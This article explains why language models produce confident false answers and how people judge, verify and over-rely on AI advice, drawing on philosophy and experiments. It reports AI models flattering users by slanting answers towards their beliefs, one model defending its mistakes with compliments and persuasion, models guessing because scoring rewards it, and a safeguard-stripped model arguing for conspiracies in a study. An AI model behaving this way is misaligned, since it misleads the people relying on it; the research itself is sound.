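# How people detect persuasive but false AI output, and whether human judgement resists over-reliance

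## Why AI gives false answers that sound true

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They are right about many things, but they sometimes present a false or invented statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. A persuasive falsehood is a false AI answer that a reasonable reader would be inclined to accept, whatever caused it. Researchers study how well people can tell such answers from true ones. They also study over-reliance, which means following wrong AI advice when checking it or judging alone would have worked better.

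In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and all three years are wrong (Kalai finished in 2001).

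Each answer looks plausible. The titles sound like those of machine-learning dissertations, and the universities all produce such dissertations. Someone who saw all three answers would know that at least two were wrong, but people usually see only one, and nothing in it shows whether it is true.

AI models often give wrong answers without a hedge, such as "I think" or "might", to show that they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Most of these were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such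 as "definitely". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was still a weak guide. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader who assumed the more hedged one was wrong, and guessed when they were equally hedged, would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The incomplete questions are more telling, because a model that answers one has to choose a chief without enough information. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Leading commercial models may do better than these five. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" probably made the models hedge less, but many real users also want concise answers.

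### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, a first stage in which the model practises predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in that text aren't labelled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. Unless a developer adds something like a search tool, no step in this process checks a sentence against the facts.

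Language models learn patterns from text, so their accuracy depends on whether there is a pattern to find. Spelling and punctuation follow consistent rules, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts follow no such rules. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photographs. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

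Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones drawn at random, and the task of sorting the valid from the invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible false statements. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

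The factor of 2 corrects for the pile's half-and-half mix. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is also tiny for a birthday, because one date is true and 364 are false. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, sorting true claims about it from false ones is guesswork, with an error rate near one half. The bound is then close to 1, as one would expect for a guess among 365 dates.

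As a rule of thumb, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least the share of facts such as birthdays that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how many remain unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), retains the result that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors even when the training text is error-free, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

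A model can be fluent and still wrong because its training text contains countless examples of the tone of a reference answer and the form of a dissertation title, but may contain a particular title only once or never. Facts that people repeat often also appear often in that text, so models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, calls these systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. The phrase goes too far if it suggests that truth plays no part.

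Some hallucinations have other causes. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, though the answer is 1. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count, and a later model counted reliably by spelling the word out step by step. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, although later training removes many popular misconceptions. Other errors depend on how the user words the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes these from errors that recur however the question is phrased. Because some errors recur, getting the same reply to two phrasings is weaker evidence that the reply is correct than it may seem.

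### Why models guess

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. A model can avoid falsehoods by answering less, so the disagreement is mainly about whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

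The way developers grade models discourages "I don't know" answers, according to Kalai and colleagues. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests, but anyone can verify that this scoring rule rewards guessing.

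Developers also ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more like the ones those people preferred. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This training can therefore reward a confident tone whether or not the facts are right. Evaluators also recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent, according to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025).

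A model that sounds sure may still contain a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, showing that the probabilities the pretrained version assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. But readers don't see those probabilities in the text the model writes.

### Honest error, flattery and instructed deception

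An honest error is a falsehood that nobody wanted. The dissertation titles are an example, and Axios reports that similar errors have put invented quotations into published journalism. "Honest" here describes the circumstances and implies nothing about motives inside the model.

AI models can flatter users by slanting answers towards what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who asks why a supplement cures migraine may get a list of reasons, where a neutral question would have brought up the lack of evidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* attributes this to training for approval, since raters prefer responses that agree with them. Challenging an answer is not a reliable way to find out whether it is right. The model often agrees at once and then makes another error. But in a Harvard study described by Axios, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried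 to expose a model's mistakes, it defended its answers with persuasion techniques, including compliments, and used more of them the harder they pushed.

In instructed deception, a person tells the model to produce a convincing falsehood. Propagandists and experimenters both do this. For instance, in *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used seven language models to generate truthful and fake news fragments for people to judge.

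Experiments often study honest errors by instructing a model to argue for a wrong answer to a question whose right answer is known. This is much easier than finding honest errors, which turn up unpredictably among good answers. But it could make people look worse or better at detection than they are in ordinary use, because the two kinds of error may not be equally hard to detect. Instructed falsehoods may be harder to detect because a model told to deceive often has the right answer available, so it can choose the most defensible wrong one and leave out whatever would expose it, whereas an answer containing an honest error may contradict itself two paragraphs later. On the other hand, they may be easier to detect because experimenters need questions with well-documented answers, while honest errors cluster in rare facts, which readers are least likely to have met elsewhere.

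### How often leading models guess now

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis directly measures honest errors in current models with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer its 3,000 open-answer questions without tools such as web search, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partly or declined. The rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the correct answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

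On this measure, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's other published scores allow a rough estimate of how many of all 3,000 questions each model got wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most accurate model on the test, is a useful comparison.

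| Model | Guessing rate (wrong ÷ all not correct) | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | between 58% and 79% | between 12% and 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly. For readers, a more useful figure is the chance that an answer is wrong when the model chooses to give one. Leaving aside partly right answers, this is about 21% for Opus 5.5 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures don't apply to everyday use, where many questions are easier and models can often search the web.

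Guessing rates have fallen between some model releases and risen between others. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra, but on the current version GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, while accuracy gained ten points. Developers can evidently build models that decline to answer far more often, and they currently make quite different choices about how often their models should do so.

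### Spotting a falsehood and spotting a machine

Whether people can recognise a false answer is a separate question from whether they can tell that a machine wrote it, because both people and machines write true and false things. Someone using a chatbot already knows where the answer came from, but still has to decide whether to believe it.

Loth and colleagues asked 504 participants to rate news fragments on two sliders, one for human or machine origin and one for real or fake content. Participants were right 58.4% of the time about machine-written text and 68.1% of the time about fake content, where chance would give 50%. The gap was clearest for truthful machine-written text. Participants identified its origin only 44.6% of the time, worse than chance, but judged its truth correctly 65.8% of the time. The machine-written texts came from GPT-4o and older models, so the exact rates are probably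 out of date. Participants who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more likely to suspect a machine author (a correlation of 0.20), but they were hardly any more accurate.

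## Whether someone who does not know a subject can judge an answer about it

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which leaves them badly placed to judge the reply. The difficulty is much older than computers. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. For AI, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

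1. People mostly ask about things they don't know.
2. Judging an answer directly takes the knowledge they lack.
3. They therefore have to judge by indirect signs, such as fluency, detail, confidence or the reputation of the source.
4. A persuasive falsehood can have all the same signs.

If all four premises hold, a layperson cannot tell a persuasive falsehood from a true answer by judging the answer. Premise 1 is only roughly true, since people also ask for help with work they understand. Premise 4 is nearly true by the definition of a persuasive falsehood, so the argument does not show how many AI errors are persuasive. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed mostly about premises 2 and 3.

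### Relying on people who know more

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could investigate any one of these beliefs but not all of them. He argues that they can still be rational, because a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's evidence is then about the expert rather than the claim.

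Hardwig argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who refused to rely on experts would have cruder and less tested beliefs. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

On this view, accepting an answer one can't check is not foolish in itself. But Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A doctor's advice about a drug normally leads back to researchers who ran a trial. A chatbot's answer may lead back to such people or to no one, and the user can't tell which from the answer. When three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, the chain didn't end with anyone who had the evidence.

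Hardwig doubts that laypeople can do much about this. He thinks that asking good questions exposes only the more obvious quacks, and that consulting a second expert just extends their reliance on experts.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could be justified in believing one of two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or isn't confident enough in them to use them. An expert has many true beliefs about the subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

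A chatbot may not be an expert in this sense, but *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?* (2024) suggests that novices treat its output as expert testimony anyway. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system could deserve trust as an authority whether or not it is an expert, so Goldman's list is worth trying either way. Magnus (2025) is less hopeful. In *On trusting chatbots*, he surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem.

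Experts' arguments rest mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't judge to be true or false, so a novice can seldom accept such an argument on its merits. The novice may still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Smoothness is even weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which writes smoothly about nearly everything.

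In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger, at 4.11 on a five-point scale compared with 3.84 for the arguments against, although an automated fact-check found the claims in them less accurate. Participants may have rated these arguments higher partly because they agreed with them, since they had picked theories they already found partly credible.

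**Agreement.** If most experts side with one of the two, the novice seems to have an easy way to choose. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, however reliable he is. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. When sources X and Y both endorse a claim, the odds should be multiplied by:

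[P(X endorses it, if true) ÷ P(X endorses it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

Suppose X endorses the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 50% when it is false, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by a further 1.8 and raises the probability to about 88%. So Y must have some chance of catching X's mistakes, but doesn't have to be fully independent of X.

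In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He accepts, though, that counting experts is often a bad idea.

A second chatbot may not catch the first one's error, because the two may have learned from many of the same web pages. How the user asks also matters. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested language models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with prompts that included an answer someone had endorsed. When the endorsed answer was wrong, models switched to it more often if the endorser was, for example, a board-certified physician than if it was a student, and they became more confident in the error. Models that reason step by step were about as susceptible. The endorsers were people, not chatbots, but it would be prudent to ask the second chatbot the question without mentioning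 the first answer or who gave it.

**Appraisals.** Degrees and professional licences record what other experts thought of someone. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its score on independent tests. These scores help people choose a model but are much less useful for judging a particular answer, because someone who knows that a model gets a fifth of its answers wrong still doesn't know which ones. A patient can also tell from a medical degree roughly where a doctor's expertise stops, whereas a chatbot will answer medical and tax questions alike.

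**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evidence of this kind is one of the easier kinds for novices to get, because they can often find out who is paying an expert. Checking for a motive is little help when a chatbot makes an unintentional error, because there is no motive to find. If someone has instructed the model to deceive, the user may have no way of knowing. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the researchers told the model which side to argue, and participants rated it as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

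Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A statement that only experts can check now (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). This answers the objection that a novice who can't tell whether today's answer is right presumably couldn't tell about last year's either. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the mechanic has fixed it. There are so many possible repairs that a mechanic who keeps choosing the right one is unlikely to be guessing.

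Chatbot users get this kind of evidence when code runs or a recipe works, and the experiments on repeated use examine what they learn from it. But users can't check many answers this way, and a good record on common questions is weak evidence about rare facts, where errors are more frequent. Developers also keep replacing their models. Goldman argues that novices can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train, but trust in one model may not extend to the next, because the new model may guess more often.

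### The case that people are hard to fool

Goldman's evidence is mostly about the source. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people also examine what they are told, usually without noticing. They call the mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed "epistemic vigilance". They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

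Vigilance towards content works through comprehension. To understand a remark, a listener calls up related beliefs, and tends to notice any conflict with them. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice a problem without any medical knowledge, because they know that doctors train for many years. This is a good reply to premise 2, which assumes that people who haven't studied a subject know nothing that bears on it. Laypeople know a great deal that is related to subjects they have never studied, and some false answers conflict with it.

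Older experiments seemed to show that people believe a statement first and check it later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

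Even when they are vigilant, most readers won't notice a made-up dissertation title, because it conflicts with nothing they believe. A chatbot also faces less social pressure to be honest than a person does. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people are honest largely because their listeners are watchful. But *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a chatbot gives its answers in private, where fact-checkers never see them. Developers measure errors and hear complaints, which puts some pressure on the model as a whole but hardly any on a particular answer.

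Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, has since argued more broadly that people are less gullible than most scholars suppose. He argues that people are hard to influence. Leaflets and automated calls have a net effect close to zero on presidential elections, and Nazi propaganda barely moved its audience. In his view, people more often go wrong by rejecting true messages, for instance about vaccines, than by accepting false ones, and the false ones they do accept are mainly those that feel intuitively right. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that responding to small cues such as an appealing advert needn't be gullible, but adds that it still gives manipulators an opening. Mercier's examples also differ from chatbot use, because leaflets and propaganda reach people who didn't ask for them, while a chatbot user has asked a question and wants an answer.

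Mercier's view leads to a testable prediction that if people respond to the quality of arguments, true claims should be easier to argue for than false ones, because there is more and better evidence for them. Costello and colleagues compare this with two alternatives. One is that AI argues equally well for true and false claims. The other is that false claims have the advantage, because a model free to invent evidence can invent the most convincing kind. The persuasion experiments address how large the advantage of true claims is in practice.

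### Judging an answer and verifying it

Mercier once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking stranger who said he was a hospital doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. The man handed over a business card and said his secretary would wire the money back. There was no such doctor, and no secretary at the number on the card. Mercier misjudged the story, but he could have checked it by calling the number before paying.

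Judging an answer means deciding whether to believe it based on the answer itself, its apparent source and what one already knows. Verifying it means getting further evidence that would probably be different if the answer were false. Fluency is not evidence of this kind, because a language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is true. The factor for fluency in Goldman's formula is therefore close to 1.

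Imagine someone who knows nothing about heating and asks two chatbots whether turning down the temperature of the water in the radiators will cut their gas bill. One chatbot answers yes, because cooler water returning to the boiler lets it recover more heat from its exhaust. The other answers no, because the boiler will have to run for longer. Both replies are clear, confident and full of figures. (For a modern condensing boiler, the first is right.)

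Someone who doesn't know about boilers and gets conflicting answers from two chatbots knows that at least one answer is wrong, but can do little to judge which. They could ask each chatbot to rebut the other, but both will probably produce fluent rebuttals. Hardwig would advise a layperson whose experts disagree to suspend belief where possible, and this person can do so because they don't have to decide about the boiler today.

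They can also check the answer in ways that take no expertise. They can look up what the boiler's manual recommends, or lower the setting for a few weeks and compare the meter readings with those from weeks of similar weather. Or they can ask a heating engineer, preferably without revealing which answer they are hoping for. They still have to take the engineer's word on trust, as Hardwig would point out, but the engineer has experience with boilers and so has a real chance of catching the chatbot's mistake.

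The sceptical argument applies much more to judging an answer than to verifying it. Its second premise is that judging an answer takes knowledge the layperson lacks, but a layperson can verify some answers without that knowledge, for example by reading a meter.

Verification isn't always easy. People shouldn't test whether two medicines are safe together by taking them, and an answer about medieval trade has no practical result they could test. Some sources are too technical to help, as Hardwig found with the mathematics behind relativity. A long answer may also contain a false claim among dozens of true ones. Few people will check them all, so most have to judge which ones to verify.

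## What counts as detection and what counts as over-reliance

Someone who gets advice from an AI system can follow it or override it, which means keeping or choosing a different answer. The advice can be right or wrong. If the question has only two possible answers, this gives four outcomes:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Right answer | Wrong answer, possibly over-reliance |
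| **Person overrides it** | Wrong answer, under-reliance | Right answer |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these outcomes with ten decisions on which the AI is right seven times. Someone who follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the other three gets all ten decisions right, while someone who follows the three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones gets only four right. Both follow the AI seven times, so how often people follow advice doesn't show how well they use it.

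Following wrong advice is over-reliance only if the person had a better option, but many researchers use a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is easier to count this way, but the count includes people who would have been wrong anyway and had no way to check the advice.

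Over-reliance also differs from habitually handing one's thinking to a machine, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls overdependence. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has over-relied once, while one who no longer writes code without AI may be overdependent even if the code is good.

All these counts require a known correct answer, which some advice doesn't have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Over-reliance is also hard to measure in writing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story and measured how closely their text resembled an AI's suggestions. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so a close resemblance showed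 that the AI had influenced the writer but not that the writer had made an error.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, while reliance is acting on the advice or adopting the answer. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is the best choice. Someone can also trust an adviser but reject a specific piece of advice. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence affect what people do with advice, whatever they think of its source.

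Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying on the system more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Their questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

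Researchers often recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the advisor's reliability. Calibrated trust and a chatbot's test scores both help people choose an advisor, but neither helps them identify which answers to reject.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. In a judge-advisor design, a person (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The design comes from research on advice between people, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer before they saw the AI's advice. For numerical answers, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

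weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone values a used car at €8,000, an AI suggests €10,000, and the person settles on €9,500. They moved €1,500 of the €2,000 towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched their first answer.

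The weight of advice measures influence, whether the advice was good or bad. If the car is really worth €9,800, the advice cut the person's error from €1,800 to €300. If it is worth €8,200, the same advice with the same weight raised their error from €200 to €1,300. Yes-or-no questions have no halfway point, so researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

The design makes the task less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first guess, and that many real decisions don't involve one. Chatbot users in particular often have no answer of their own. But if researchers show the advice together with the question, they can't distinguish someone who took the AI's advice from someone who would have given the same answer without it.

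### Telling good advice from bad

Two people might each follow 80% of an AI's correct advice, while one follows 80% of its wrong advice and the other only 30%. The first person isn't distinguishing between right and wrong advice, but a researcher who looked only at correct advice would see no difference between them.

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of things apart from how readily they say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard formulas, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that correct advice seems more believable on average, but that some wrong advice seems more believable than some correct advice. It also assumes that a person follows any advice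 whose believability passes their acceptance threshold.

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average believability of correct and wrong advice. The threshold is written c. Researchers estimate both from how often people follow each kind of advice:

d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

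The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 follows right and wrong advice equally often. Given one right and one wrong piece of advice, a person with a d′ of 1 would find the right one more believable about 76% of the time. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c that they lean towards rejecting it. (Some researchers count overriding an error as the "yes" response, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

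An experiment with used cars shows why the distinction matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI's verdict was right 75% of the time.

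One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. A third group saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The published figures give these approximate values of d′ and c:

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | d′ | c | Final answers right |
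|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

The group with the most information got the most answers right, mainly because it accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. Its threshold for accepting advice was much lower than that of the group with only the overall verdict, but it was only slightly better at spotting errors, as measured by d′. If its d′ had been 0.31, the same as the verdict-only group's, and it had still followed 77.4% of the correct advice, it would have overridden about six fewer wrong verdicts out of 240. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than the average of any of the four groups.

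Across the experiment, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of listings. They were wrong to do so on 20.8% of all listings and right on 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one.

Showing people the separate verdicts made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted. On listings where they agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was not evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues point out that both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, much like the followers in Goldman's example of the guru.

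These values of d′ are approximate because they come from pooled rates, and pooling people with different thresholds usually makes d′ smaller than it is for a typical person. Calculating d′ for each person would be no better here, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts. Someone who followed all four would have a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, but an estimate from four cases is still very rough. Participants also saw the advice together with the listing, so d′ partly reflects what they knew about cars.

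Accuracy can also stay the same while people become more accepting. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants were about equally accurate with different kinds of AI support, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent this shift.

The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right and how much each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. Using the formulas above, the best threshold is:

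best c = ln(odds that advice is wrong × relative cost of following wrong advice) ÷ d′

The relative cost is how many times worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject correct advice. In the car experiment, the odds that advice was wrong were one to three. If both mistakes were equally bad, someone with a d′ of 0.31 should have a threshold of about −3.5 and follow practically all the advice. By that standard, the participants relied on the AI too little, even though they followed more than half of its wrong advice. If following wrong advice were three times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best threshold would be 0, and the same participants would have relied on the AI too much.

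### Reasonable deference

Reasonable deference means following an advisor when the evidence one has suggests that the advisor is more likely to be right than oneself, and checking is impossible or not worth the effort. Hardwig defended this kind of reliance on human experts. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, and they also remark that doing so need not be irrational.

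Reasonable deference will sometimes lead to a wrong answer. A patient who follows a highly reliable diagnostic system, for example, has a good strategy even when the system makes a mistake. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld therefore distinguish judging reliance by how the advice turned out from judging it by how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction.

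Rejecting some of an AI's advice at random doesn't help people who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. If an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a person who follows all of its advice will also be right on 70%. A person who follows a random 70% of its advice will be right on 58%, according to a formula that Schoeffer and colleagues derive (49% from following correct advice and 9% from overriding wrong advice).

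Most people have some ability to discriminate, so their doubts are worth something. How much a doubt is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong to begin with. Imagine a person who doubts half of an AI's wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones. Their d′ is about 0.84, well above that of any group in the car experiment. They ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the AI answers 95% of them correctly:

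- Of the 50 wrong answers, they doubt 25.
- Of the 950 right answers, they doubt 190.
- Of the 215 answers they doubt, only 25 are wrong, or about 12%.

If this person overrides every answer they doubt, they correct 25 errors and create 190 new ones. If the AI is right only half the time, the same person doubts 250 wrong answers and 100 right ones. About 71% of the doubted answers are then wrong, so overriding them is a good policy.

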